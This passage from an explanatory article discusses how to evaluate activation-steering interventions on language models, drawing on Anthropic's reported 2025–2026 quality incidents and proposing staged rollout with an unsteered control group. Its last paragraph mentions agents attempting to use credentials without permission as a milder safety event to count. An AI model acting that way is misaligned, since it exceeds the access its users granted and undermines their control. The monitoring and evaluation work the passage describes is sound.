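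Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow for models unlike the ones used for calibration, and they tested no steered models. A developer could run both PACE and the full agent benchmark on about twenty combinations of intervention and strength and compare the predicted losses with the measured ones. It could then refit the weights on some of the interventions and test them on the rest. If the predictions were accurate for the interventions left out of the fit, PACE could replace many of the agent runs.

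Until somebody does this, short questions are more useful for rejecting settings than for approving them. A large fall in score on 100 varied questions is a good reason to try a lower strength first, but an unchanged score is little evidence of how the model will do on a 200-step task.

### Losses that Anthropic's tests missed

A good set of benchmarks can still miss a drop in quality that customers notice. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's responses worse. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer contexts, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and their later messages were likely to go there too.

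Anthropic's evaluations didn't reveal the problem. Its 2025 report *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes and partly to the company relying too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Such a fault is hard to detect from the average success rate. Suppose it halves the success rate on 0.8% of requests, from 60% to 30%. Overall success would fall by 0.24 percentage points, and detecting that would take roughly 650,000 independent runs in each condition. A gated intervention that triggered wrongly on 0.8% of requests could lower the average by a similarly small amount. The developer would therefore have to examine the affected requests separately.

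A second set of failures, in spring 2026, resembles the risks of steering even more closely. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

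The bug appeared only in sessions idle long enough for the server to drop the cache, and a steered model's behaviour might also change at that point. A benchmark that runs without a pause would never test this case.

In the same period, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss. After release, two models scored 3% lower on one evaluation in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the line four days after introducing it. A single sentence in a prompt can lower scores this way, so an intervention that changes the activations at every token deserves at least as much testing.

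### Releasing the intervention in stages

Anthropic's remedies include running evaluations continuously on the production system, having more staff use the exact public version, and introducing risky changes gradually. For an activation intervention, the developer could start with its own employees, then turn it on for a random 1% of users, and expand only if the results stayed within limits set beforehand. The developer should keep an unsteered group throughout to separate the intervention's effect from the effects of other product changes.

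The test should assign steering by user instead of by request. If each request were assigned separately, the same conversation would contain steered and unsteered text, and damage from a steered turn would appear in both groups. The servers would also have to keep separate caches for the two groups. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and would need to check each one, because a fault in the code that adds the vector might affect only some of them.

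Ratings and complaints are too imprecise to be the only measure. In both incidents, Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing users' reports from normal variation. Developers can learn more from logs of agents' actions. In an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions and 234,760 tool calls, described by InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, and a comparison over time can't rule out changes in what users were asking for. With randomly assigned groups, the developer could calculate the same measure for steered and unsteered users over the same weeks.

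The developer can also use the unsteered group to check whether the intervention still improves safety in real use. Serious harm is rare, so the developer would probably have to count milder events, such as attempts to use credentials without permission. If these were no less common with the steered model, there would be little reason to expand the release, even if the intervention had no drawbacks.
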